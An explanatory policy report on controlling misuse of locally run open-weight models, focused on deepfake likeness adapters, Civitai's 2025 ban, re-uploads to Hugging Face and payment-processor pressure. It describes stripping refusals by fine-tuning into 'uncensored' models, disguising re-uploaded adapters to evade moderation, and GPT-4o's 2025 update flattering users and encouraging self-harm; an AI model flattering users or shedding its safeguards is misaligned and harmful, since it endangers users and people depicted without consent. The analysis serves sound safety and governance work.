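# Controlling misuse of open-weight AI models that run on private computers

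## Where a model that runs locally can still be controlled

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. Some of these models write text and computer code, and others make images or video. Most AI users type into a website or an app, and the model runs on a company's servers. This is called hosted inference ("inference" means running a trained model). With local inference, people run the model on their own hardware, and no provider sees the prompts or the outputs.

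People have ordinary reasons to run models privately, but some use that privacy to do serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). People also use such tools to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes fake sexual images of real people. A rule that applies only to companies running models on servers doesn't cover people who do this at home.

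There is therefore interest in acting before a model runs on a private computer, by controlling the sites that distribute models, the small add-on files that customise them, training data or computing power. Governments have regulated physical goods in a similar way for decades. They restrict pesticides, gun parts, chemicals used to make methamphetamine and fertilisers that can be made into explosives. Some now also want checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

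### What a host can do

When a company hosts a model, users reach it through the company's servers, so the company can log every prompt. It can check both prompts and answers with a classifier, a program that flags banned content. It can also ask customers who they are and close their accounts.

A developer that hosts its own model can also withdraw it after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case in which a developer shut off access entirely. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give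 any foreign person access to two of its hosted models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

Skilled attackers who get ten attempts still beat these safeguards about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues. But a host that misses an attack still has the log and can close the attacker's account later.

None of this carries over to local inference. The developer has no traffic to log and no account to close. A filter is a separate program, and whoever runs the model decides whether to start it. The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI can't roll those copies back as it did with GPT-4o. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,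 2026), written jointly by the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also concludes that customer checks, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where a model runs all depend on the developer controlling the interface, which the developer gives up by releasing the weights.

Open-weight models do not always run locally. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. Someone who wants to use one of the largest models will probably rent time on another company's servers, and that company can log and filter use like any other host. Misuse on home computers is therefore mainly a problem with small and mid-sized models, and with larger ones that someone has compressed.

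### Safeguards inside the weights

A downloaded model keeps the behavior its developer trained into its weights. For most models, that includes refusing certain requests.

Refusals have been a weak control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests of recent open-weight models. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then examined Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The trade news site TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations either.

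Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) that refusals are not a durable safeguard. Before release, it trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks. These versions offered nothing beyond what people could already download, so the company released the weights. The reasoning is fair for a single release, but each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can therefore add up even when every release looks acceptable on its own.

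Researchers have tried to build models that resist retraining. Developers of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best withstand several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data appears more robust for some subjects. Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature", and the 2026 work just described does not overturn that conclusion.

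Developers also publish little about what they do. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten heavily downloaded language-model families from 2025:

- Six mention choosing training data with safety in mind, some of them in a sentence or two.
- One, gpt-oss, comes with tests of what happens when somebody tampers with the model.
- None mentions training the model to resist tampering.

A developer may of course do more than it writes down.

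Legal terms also provide little control. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had permissive software licences, which impose almost no restrictions on use. Even where a policy binds the user, the developer has no practical way to detect a breach.

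Meanwhile, open-weight models are improving. AISI estimated that the best ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It did not measure the gap in other skills.

Better defences against tampering would help, but their effect is limited because someone needs to remove them only once. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without any skill. A defence that makes tampering take a month instead of an afternoon deters most individuals from trying, but they can still download the altered model if one person does the work and uploads it.

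### From training data to the home computer

So the place to look is the route by which a model reaches the user. It has seven steps.

The first places to control a model are its training data and the computing power used to train it. The developer chooses the data, and chipmakers and cloud companies supply the machines. For large models, few firms are involved. Controls at this stage are durable because they act before any weights exist, and nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. They don't affect models already in circulation.

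The next point of control is release. Only the developer can decide to release the weights, and it cannot reverse that decision, but it can proceed gradually. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, which gave UK AISI and CAISI at most eleven days between the launch and the planned release.

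After release, no single party controls the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new examples. The result is called a derivative model, or an uncensored model if the purpose was to remove the refusals. The one exception is that some companies offer fine-tuning on their own servers and never hand over the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, notes that the provider can then monitor use and revoke access.

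Repackaging lets many models run on ordinary computers. Someone converts the model file to another format, or stores each weight with less precision so that it takes up less memory. Hobbyists do much of this work, and they don't need permission once the weights are public.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face, Civitai and the Chinese site ModelScope are sites where people upload and download models. They are another point of control because a few companies serve a great many users. A hub can delete a file, demand identification or put a model behind a request form. Tse and colleagues count distribution platforms among the main remaining ways to control a model after its release, but they note that people often re-upload modified models without the original restrictions on use. Hubs also cannot monitor what people do with a model after downloading it.

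The next possible point of control is the runtime software, which loads the weights and produces the output. Volunteers and small companies write most of it and publish the source code. They could build in a filter, but users could remove it or keep using an older version without it.

The home computer comes last, and its owner controls it. The state can get there with a search warrant, usually after the harm.

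A chokepoint is a step that most users must pass through and few parties control. Data and computing power, the release decision and the model hub come closest to this description, while fine-tuning, repackaging and runtime software don't fit it. Khawam applies the same test to export controls. On this view, they can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Adapters

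Much of what people share on hubs is adapters rather than whole models. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes what a base model produces, for example so that it draws one particular person. The usual kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to make large language models cheaper to customise.

A model consists largely of matrices, which are big grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix. Hu and colleagues instead leave the original matrix W unchanged and learn a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The customised model then uses W + BA. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. A low rank is often enough, because the change a new task requires tends to be much simpler than the model itself.

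The saving is easy to work out. The number of values in an adapter for one matrix is the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. Take a matrix of 4096 by 4096:

- The full matrix holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- A rank-16 adapter for it holds 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% as many.

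Suppose a model has seven billion weights and an adapter of this kind modifies 128 such matrices. At two bytes per number, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes and the adapter about 34 megabytes, which is about 400 times less. Hu and colleagues saved even more with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, cutting the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

File size affects who can distribute a model or adapter. Storing and serving thousands of 14-gigabyte models is expensive, so large models depend on large hubs, but a 34-megabyte adapter can be shared on any file-sharing site or in a chat group. For adapters, hubs mostly add search, previews and an audience. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made LoRA adapters on Civitai and Hugging Face. An adapter needs the base model it was made for, but this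 helps regulators little because the base model is usually popular, lawful and already on the user's disk.

Detection is harder because a moderator cannot tell what an adapter draws by looking at its two grids of numbers. The moderator can read the title and look at the sample images, or load the adapter into its base model and test it, which takes time and requires knowing what to test for. The uploader can also add BA to W and publish the sum, which looks like any other full model. A hub that guesses the right base model can subtract it and see that something has changed, but not what the change is for. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing which models were derived from which across a whole hub would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. Those methods also do not yet handle models made by blending several others.

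### Precursor control and displacement

A rule that forbids model hubs from hosting adapters built to make CSAM is a precursor control. It restricts an ingredient or tool that the harm requires, whereas a law against making CSAM prohibits the harm itself. Precursor controls are appealing when the harm happens in private but the ingredient is distributed openly. Their persistent weakness is displacement, in which the restricted activity moves to another supplier, place, ingredient or method.

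A simple relation captures this:

net reduction = R(1 − d)

R is the drop in activity at the controlled point, and d is the share of the lost activity that reappears elsewhere. As a hypothetical example, suppose users download a type of adapter 10,000 times a month from one hub. After the hub bans it, downloads there drop to 4,000, so R is 6,000. Other sites pick up 4,500 of the lost downloads, so d is 0.75. The net reduction is R × (1 − d) = 6,000 × 0.25 = 1,500. The hub could accurately report a 60% cut even though total downloads fell by only 15%.

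R is usually easy to measure because the controlled party keeps records. Measuring d is hard because the activity moves to places where nobody counts it, so early reports on a new control will tend to overstate its effect. In principle, d can even exceed 1 if publicity from the ban attracts new users. One download can also produce any number of images, so a fall in downloads need not mean an equal fall in harm.

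### Five questions for any control

The relation gives a result only after the fact. Five questions help predict that result, whether the item is a drum of chemicals or a file.

1. How concentrated is supply? If three companies handle most of the trade, a regulator has three companies to deal with, and R can be large. If thousands of hobbyists can each supply the item, enforcement becomes a chase.

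2. How easily can users substitute something else? This mostly sets d. For models, substitutes include another hub, another base model, or an adapter trained at home.

3. Can the party in control recognise a harmful item? A chemical has a fixed formula that a laboratory can test for. An adapter has a description, which its uploader wrote. Poor recognition fails in both directions, letting bad files through and taking down good ones.

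4. How much of the use is legitimate? With open-weight models in general the answer is a great deal. AISI lists private hosting that sends no data back to the developer, and a stable base that no provider can alter or withdraw. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, who runs the closed-model company Anthropic, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". An adapter built to make sexual images of one real person is another matter. The lawful use that a control destroys appears nowhere in R(1 − d), and someone has to weigh it separately.

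5. Do existing copies run out? People use up chemicals and have to buy more, so a limit on new supply bites as the old stock shrinks. A weights file never wears out, and copying it costs almost nothing. It can only go out of date. That may be some comfort with hacking, where an attacker wants a model that keeps pace with the defenders. It is little comfort with NCII, since an image generator that can already produce a convincing likeness will still do so in ten years.

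## Civitai and adapters that copy a real person's likeness

The best-documented attempt to control adapters took place at Civitai, a site opened in 2022 where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Civitai allowed adapters that copied the appearance of a named real person until May 2025, when it banned them all. Researchers had counted many of these adapters before the ban, and others looked for copies afterwards, so there is some evidence on both the drop at Civitai and the displacement to other sites.

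### What Civitai hosted before the ban

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the main count of models made to produce deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. The study used each model's name, tags, description and download figures, and for ethical reasons did not generate any images. Civitai let uploaders tag a model "Celebrity", and an initial check showed that nearly all models with this tag were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. The study found 34,439 models with the tag up to December 2024, of which 80% were LoRA adapters. People had downloaded the tagged models 14,908,183 times in total.

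The study's other well-known figure, that 96% of deepfake models target women, comes from a smaller sample, although Ghosh and colleagues apply it to all 35,000. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two popular families of general-purpose image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They dropped variants that few people used and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Of these, 2,083 copied an identifiable person, and 2,008 of those people (96.4%) appeared to be women, judging by their names. Women also predominated in the larger set, where 97 of the 100 most downloaded models copied a woman, one copied a man and two covered mixed groups.

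One user had uploaded 975 of the models, but about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Making an adapter took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer, so a ban on sharing could not stop people from training their own. Not all the subjects were famous. One person depicted by a "Celebrity" adapter had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

It is hard to say how many of these adapters people used to make sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work), but they had a reason to be discreet because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, the rule covered images on the site but not what an adapter could produce once downloaded. An uploader could therefore comply by posting non-sexual sample pictures. Some descriptions hinted at sexual uses, and one said the maker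 had trained the adapter on explicit images.

### Paid requests

In late 2023 Civitai added "bounties". A user describes something they want, and other users compete to make it for a reward in Buzz, a virtual currency that Civitai sells at 1,000 to the dollar. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* that many early bounties were for the likenesses of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for the likeness of a private person with no significant public presence online.

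Ghosh and colleagues collected all the public bounties they could find, 4,847 dating from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. They separated out the explicit ones using Civitai's own ratings of the sample images, used a language model to sort the rest by theme, and had a person check every bounty the model flagged as a deepfake. The language model would not process images from the explicit bounties, so it used only their titles and descriptions. The study therefore probably misses some explicit requests in which only a picture identified the target.

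It found 323 requests for a real person's likeness, or 6.7% of all bounties. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 were openly explicit, though that count is weak evidence of what the requesters did later. Across all bounties, most (2,984) asked for a LoRA, which people can reuse and share, rather than a finished picture.

At some point between 17 and 22 August 2024, nine months before the general ban, Civitai prohibited bounties for depictions of real people. It did not enforce the rule consistently, and such bounties persisted. The site also had a notice for these pages, which told users that only non-sexual images were allowed and let the person depicted ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit deepfake bounties but only 58.3% of the explicit ones.

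### The spring of 2025

The rules then changed quickly:

- On 23 April 2025 Civitai introduced stricter content rules, according to Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, a study of harmful image models on eight hubs.
- In early May it told users that payment processors, the firms that handle card payments for merchants, were pressing it to change its policies.
- On 23 May it lost the ability to take card payments.
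- The same month it announced a ban on all models designed to copy a real person, whether or not they were sexual.

404 Media, in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reported that Civitai attributed the ban to pressure from payment processors and new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The site gave uploaders brief notice before removing their models.

At least 50,000 likeness models were removed from Civitai, according to a list that Wagner and Cetinić gave 404 Media. Their paper, *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (2026), studied more than 230,000 Civitai models. Hawkins and colleagues had counted only 34,439 likeness models, but the two numbers are compatible. Uploads in December 2024 were running at almost 2,400 a month, and five more months at that rate would bring the total to about 46,000. Some likeness models also presumably lacked the "Celebrity"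 tag.

Openly advertised likeness models are now much scarcer. Using data up to 31 May 2026, Wang and colleagues searched Civitai and seven other sites for image models that advertise something the sites' own policies prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, and Civitai still hosted the most (10,678). Most of these models make sexual pictures or copy other people's characters. Only 935, across all eight sites, advertised a real person's likeness. The comparison with 50,000 is rough because keyword searches miss models with disguised names, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the ban removed most likeness adapters from open view. Some deepfake bounties were still on Civitai when Ghosh and colleagues wrote up their results, though they don't separate old listings from new ones.

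### The copies on Hugging Face

Users started saving models before the ban took effect. They began organising in a chat group in early May and sped up once Civitai announced the new policy. 404 Media later reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that hundreds of members were still tracking down deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. Someone had shared a program that transferred them in batches.

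More than 5,000 of the deleted models were available on Hugging Face. They had bland names such as "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name would not find them, and visitors to their pages could not tell what the files were for. The archivists ran a separate website that matched each old Civitai listing to its new copy. 404 Media found the copies by entering Wagner and Cetinić's list into that website.

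The disguise hid the files from casual visitors and from moderators who rely on names, but Hugging Face could have found them by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names are. The researchers' list included each file's hash, and a hub with the list could have found every exact copy it hosted without anyone having to work out what an adapter draws. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes for this purpose. Any change to a file gives it a new hash, but the method would still have worked well against people who were copying files in bulk and wanted them unaltered.

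Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's repeated requests for comment. A year after the ban, Hugging Face was still the main storage for at least one large archive of image models. This archive, which Wang and colleagues examined closely, mostly lists models from other hubs, including deleted ones, and links to copies rather than holding the files itself. Its listings for harmful models linked to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories (project pages). Most of these pages had no description (62%) or an empty one (18%), and fewer than 12% carried Hugging Face's label for adult material. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the files copy real people, so it isn't possible to tell how many of the original 5,000 were among them.

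All of those files came from only 424 accounts, few enough for a moderation team to review by hand. The archive therefore seems to depend on a small group of committed people.

Wang and colleagues also describe a "mass migration" to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change. The largest spike in their data came that month, when the archive accounted for 62% of the harmful models added, and 79% of those arrived from Civitai on that day. The timing suggests a reaction to the new rules, but "migration" is probably the wrong word, because so many uploads in one day look more like bulk copying than thousands of separate decisions to move. Only 12% of the archive's harmful models (997 of 8,318) had been removed from their original site, so the archive was a backup for the rest. New harmful models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, although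 these counts probably leave out models that Civitai deleted before the researchers reached them.

### Why 14% is not a displacement rate

Dividing the re-uploads by the best-known count of likeness models gives:

5,000 / 35,000 ≈ 0.14, or about 14%

For several reasons, this figure does not measure d, the share of lost activity that reappears elsewhere, and it does not show that the ban eliminated the other 86%.

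First, the numbers come from different sets of models. The 35,000 models had a particular tag in December 2024, while the 5,000 are from a list of models that Civitai deleted in or after May 2025. It is better to divide the 5,000 by that list's own total of at least 50,000, which gives 10% or less.

More importantly, both are shares of files, and what matters is use. Downloads were very uneven. The 100 most popular models in Hawkins and colleagues' count had 1,432,393 downloads between them, or about 14,300 each. The other 34,339 averaged about 390. Suppose that the archivists saved those 100 and that the remaining 4,900 re-uploads were merely average. The copies would then represent

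(1,432,393 + 4,900 × 392) / 14,908,183 ≈ 0.225

or 22.5% of past downloads, with only about 14% of the models. People who organise to save models presumably start with the ones they want most, so the true share could be higher still.

The 5,000 figure also covers only one destination, leaving out other hubs, file-sharing sites and private groups. It excludes copies people already had at home, and someone who downloaded an adapter in 2024 doesn't need to look for it again.

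Estimating d would require download counts for the re-uploaded likeness models, which nobody has published. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads for harmful models in the archive, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, but this covers every category and combines downloads from before and after the ban. The 5,000 is best read as the minimum number of deleted models that survived in one place.

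### Where people get the files now

Two studies of internet forums partly show what users did next. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 posts from a recurring thread on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, all posted between 9 June and 21 November 2025. They analysed only the text and trained a classifier to sort the 4chan posts by purpose, such as sharing a picture, asking for a tool or teaching a beginner.

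On 4chan, mentions of adapters, models, file-sharing services and similar resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. The researchers call this "possible displacement" from Civitai, but the evidence is weak because their data begin after the ban and there is no earlier baseline. Individual posts are more informative. One user wrote in July that people now had to make new adapters privately because of Civitai's ban, and that the user couldn't find any for two celebrities. This user had been displaced but, at least for a while, had not got what they wanted.

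The guides that circulated in the thread linked to peer-to-peer downloads of 156 adapters copying the likenesses of 141 female celebrities. That is far fewer than the 50,000 that Civitai had hosted. Many of the guides had gone offline by the time the researchers submitted their paper. Some users had moved to encrypted messaging groups, and a few said they did so because they believed the law did not reach them there.

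Only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone to make an image got a reply with a picture. Learning to make images was more promising, and a small number of people taught others how. Posts that offered instruction or shared tools made up 1.3% of the total. Among users with a consistent name, 71 started making images during the study after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously interacted with one of these teachers. The sample is small, and people who were about to start may simply have asked more questions. If the teachers do help people start, losing a convenient hub makes them more important, because a beginner can no longer just search for a name and click.

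*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a different 4chan board for 41 days from late January to early March 2026 and found 4,216 working links to models. Of these, 1,451 were for models that their makers described as sexual, including 864 for adapters that each depict a particular person. A single archive, which the researchers don't name to avoid advertising it, hosted 98.7% of the linked sexual models. The original hub had deleted 63% of the models shared there at least once, but they were still available through another link.

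This is the clearest sign that displacement lasted. The 63% is much higher than the 12% that Wang and colleagues found, probably because forum users turn to an archive mainly for what the hubs have deleted. Supply also scattered less than one might expect. Users moved from one large site to another, so there is still a chokepoint, but its operators are less cooperative. The archive that Wang and colleagues studied publishes no content policy and no procedure for requesting removal.

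Likeness adapters are also becoming less necessary. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on the board, and 55.8% of them showed people who were not celebrities. Among videos alone, the share was 60.3%. These shares are approximate, because the software that told celebrities from others was right 88% of the time in a test on 100 images. Few of the non-celebrities could have had an adapter on Civitai, but newer open-weight tools can work from a single photograph without one. The base model behind the most shared adapters accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others, which is consistent with non-celebrity images depending less on adapters.

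The ban on likeness adapters cannot have caused that shift on its own, since the single-photo tools were improving anyway. But the shift means the ban covers a shrinking part of the problem. The ban protects celebrities and influencers, whose adapters many strangers wanted, better than it protects a classmate or colleague whose picture one person wants.

Others skip local models and use commercial "nudify" services, which run on remote servers and sell credits. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 of these services on Reddit. Lawmakers in several countries are considering or adopting bans on such tools.

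### Why payment firms succeeded where reporting had not

404 Media had been reporting on Civitai and nonconsensual images since at least the launch of bounties. Civitai made some changes in response, including the August 2024 rule, which it did not enforce well. In 2025, under pressure from payment firms, Civitai deleted tens of thousands of models.

Much of the difference is financial. Bad publicity harms a site's reputation, but mostly among people who don't use it. A payment processor can stop the site from collecting money from nearly all of its customers at once, including those who only make landscapes. A hub has to pay for storage and every download, so it can't ignore the loss of that income for long. Payment firms also don't have to prove that anyone misused a particular adapter before they drop a whole type of business as too risky.

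This pressure also led Civitai to close a loophole. Its earlier policy covered only what the site displayed, so an adapter with clean sample pictures could stay up whatever its purpose. The new rule applies to any adapter that copies a real person's likeness, and the uploader's title usually made clear whether one did.

Payment pressure was not the only cause. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law the same month, makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and, from May 2026, requires sites to remove them on request. Medeiros and colleagues note that the Act does not cover people who make or share deepfake tools, so it gave Civitai no direct duty to delete adapters. But Civitai cited new regulation, and the effects of regulation and payment pressure can't be separated.

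Reporting mattered too, partly because payment firms respond to it. *AnyDream* (2023), by the investigative group Bellingcat, describes a hosted image service used to make pornographic deepfakes of a Canadian schoolteacher, among others. The service took payments through Stripe, a large processor that bans adult content. Bellingcat asked Stripe for comment, and the service's Stripe account disappeared shortly afterwards. Questioning a hub's payment provider can get a result within days, even though articles about the hub may do little by themselves.

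### The comparison with spam

Research on email spam, an older problem, offers better evidence on payment controls. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) followed the whole chain behind spam for medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They gathered three months of spam, visited the sites it advertised and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the money. Spammers had plenty of web addresses and servers and could replace them cheaply, but just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller who lost a bank needed weeks and a lot of paperwork to find another.

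McCoy and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, then studied what happened when brand owners used this. Over about two years, they made test purchases and tracked which banks sellers relied on while companies complained to the card networks about counterfeit goods. Banks closed the sellers' accounts. Many sellers found new banks, so one round of complaints had only a temporary effect, but sustained pressure drove some to stop taking cards or shut down.

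Like the spam sellers, the hub depended on card payments, and it gave in. But the spammers were selling for profit and stopped when they couldn't get paid, while most people who shared likeness adapters earned almost nothing. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploaders had received about $1,500 in tips for the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, or roughly four cents per model. The average bounty paid about $5 to $6, although some requesters may have paid more outside the site. Payment companies have no account to close when volunteers re-upload thousands of files.

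Payment controls can therefore break up a marketplace but have much less effect on the volunteers who take over from it. They should work better against commercial sellers. Wang and colleagues found model makers who sell premium versions and custom work through subscription and donation sites, including one network of 668 models with 914 completed commissions, though that network dealt mainly in pornography and fictional characters. Nudify services that sell credits resemble the spam sellers even more closely. When one of these services changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel users' rewards and credits, promotional posts about it on Reddit dropped sharply. Some users switched to competitors, as some spam sellers had switched banks.

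### Who decides what payment firms may block

The main objection to this kind of control is that it lets unelected payment companies set rules on speech. They rarely explain their decisions in public, and a user whose lawful work disappears has nobody to appeal to. A processor also earns only a small fee from any one merchant and risks fines and embarrassment if it keeps a bad one, so dropping anything doubtful is safer than judging each case carefully.

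The Civitai ban also removed two models of Vladimir Putin, which 404 Media found on Hugging Face and which somebody might well use for satire. The same kind of pressure can just as easily fall on lawful erotica or any other material that a bank finds distasteful.

Supporters of payment controls reply that doing nothing also leaves a private company in charge. Before May 2025, Civitai decided whether a woman's likeness was available for download, and her main option was to find the page and ask the site to remove it. The law gave her little help against the adapter's maker. Only payment firms had both the power to change this and a reason to use it. A company is also generally free to choose its customers.

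That reply justifies the result in this case better than it justifies the process. The deleted models were overwhelmingly of women, and Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined. It is hard to argue that protecting satire of Putin required keeping the other 50,000 online. But payment processors could use the same power where the material was mostly lawful and the harm doubtful. Medeiros and colleagues want stricter regulation of payment processors, model hubs and file-sharing services, but warn against rules so broad that they do harm themselves. Legislators could deal with much of the objection by defining the prohibited material themselves, so that processors enforce a public rule, and by requiring processors to give reasons and hear appeals from sites that lose their accounts.

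## Hugging Face: its rules and how it enforces them

Hugging Face, where volunteers stored many of the adapters that Civitai deleted, has been deciding which models to block since at least 2022. That June, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on several years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. It reproduced the board's racism and abuse, and Kilcher had already let it write thousands of posts there without telling users they came from a bot. Researchers objected publicly, and Hugging Face blocked downloads, but people kept sharing copies of the weights elsewhere.

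Staff could debate that one model on its merits, but the site is now far too large for them to do this routinely. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, reported over 2 million models in late 2025. By September 2026 the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Nvidia, the chip company that has agreed to buy it. Spending ten minutes on each of 3 million models would take a moderator 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work.

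### Rules, reports and removals

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content that is "created without explicit consent" or involves minors. It also bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). As written, the rules cover most of the misuse that worries regulators.

Enforcement has depended heavily on complaints. Anyone can report a page through a link on the site or by email. In July 2025, a week after 404 Media reported the re-uploads from Civitai, the AI policy news site Transformer easily found dozens of adapters on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Many had explicit file names. One produced sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress and had been on the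 site for almost five months.

The company's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report what they found. Tousignant did not answer when asked whether the company searched for such files itself. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to every model in its article. The company removed some, left others up, and did not ban the uploaders, whose accounts held many more models of the same kind.

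Leaving the accounts open was probably the most harmful of these choices. A few people had uploaded much of the material, and Wang and colleagues found a similar concentration a year later. Closing an account can remove hundreds of files and takes a moderator little more effort than deleting one. The uploader can open a new account, but then has to upload everything again.

Hugging Face also offers gated downloads, which require visitors to log in, share contact details and accept conditions first. The uploader normally switches the gate on and decides whom to approve, so it is only as strict as the uploader wants. Gating suits a laboratory that wants to know who has its model, but it does little when the uploader is the problem. Stokel-Walker, for example, found a gate on an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 whose creator advertised that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

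The site's most automated control is malware scanning. Hugging Face began scanning files in November 2021, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository*, and later added a scanner from the security company Protect AI. Visitors now see the scan results before they download a file. The scans are meant to catch models like one posted under the name of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which contained hidden code that searched for passwords to cloud computing accounts. People downloaded that model thousands of times before anyone noticed.

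That system doesn't work well for NCII or hacking tools. Malware harms the person who downloads it, so a warning usually deters them. Someone looking for a tool to undress a classmate in photos would take the same warning as a sign that the model does what they want. Scanners can also detect malicious code from the instructions it contains, but they can't identify a model's purpose from its weights.

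### Storing models and running them

For most files, Hugging Face only provides storage and downloads. It knows which account uploaded a model and how often people have downloaded it, but not how they use it.

Filtering is possible on Spaces because they use hosted inference. A Space is a small web app that lets a visitor try a model in a browser without installing anything. Its author writes the code, and Hugging Face usually supplies the computer that runs it, often for free. In an image-editing Space, the visitor's photograph and written request go to a server, which sends back the edited picture.

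Spaces also remove the practical obstacles to misuse, because users need no graphics card, no adapter and no knowledge of how to install either. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) counted 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. Two months later, Nvidia reported 1 million applications, so the two probably counted different things.

### The AI Forensics audit

Bouchaud and Semenzin did their audit for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms. They wanted to know whether Spaces had safeguards, whether the models behind the Spaces would produce NCII, and whether visitors asked for it.

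To check for safeguards, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They then had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3%, or about 15, had code that checked the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph. Most of the 15 used a ready-made program that comes with Stable Diffusion and returns an error if a finished picture looks sexually explicit.

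The 3% figure has some weaknesses. A language model can misread code, and a Space that sends requests to another company's server may be covered by a filter there that doesn't appear in the Space's own code. The sample was popular public Spaces rather than a random selection. Some may also run models that can't produce nudity, so a missing filter would matter less there.

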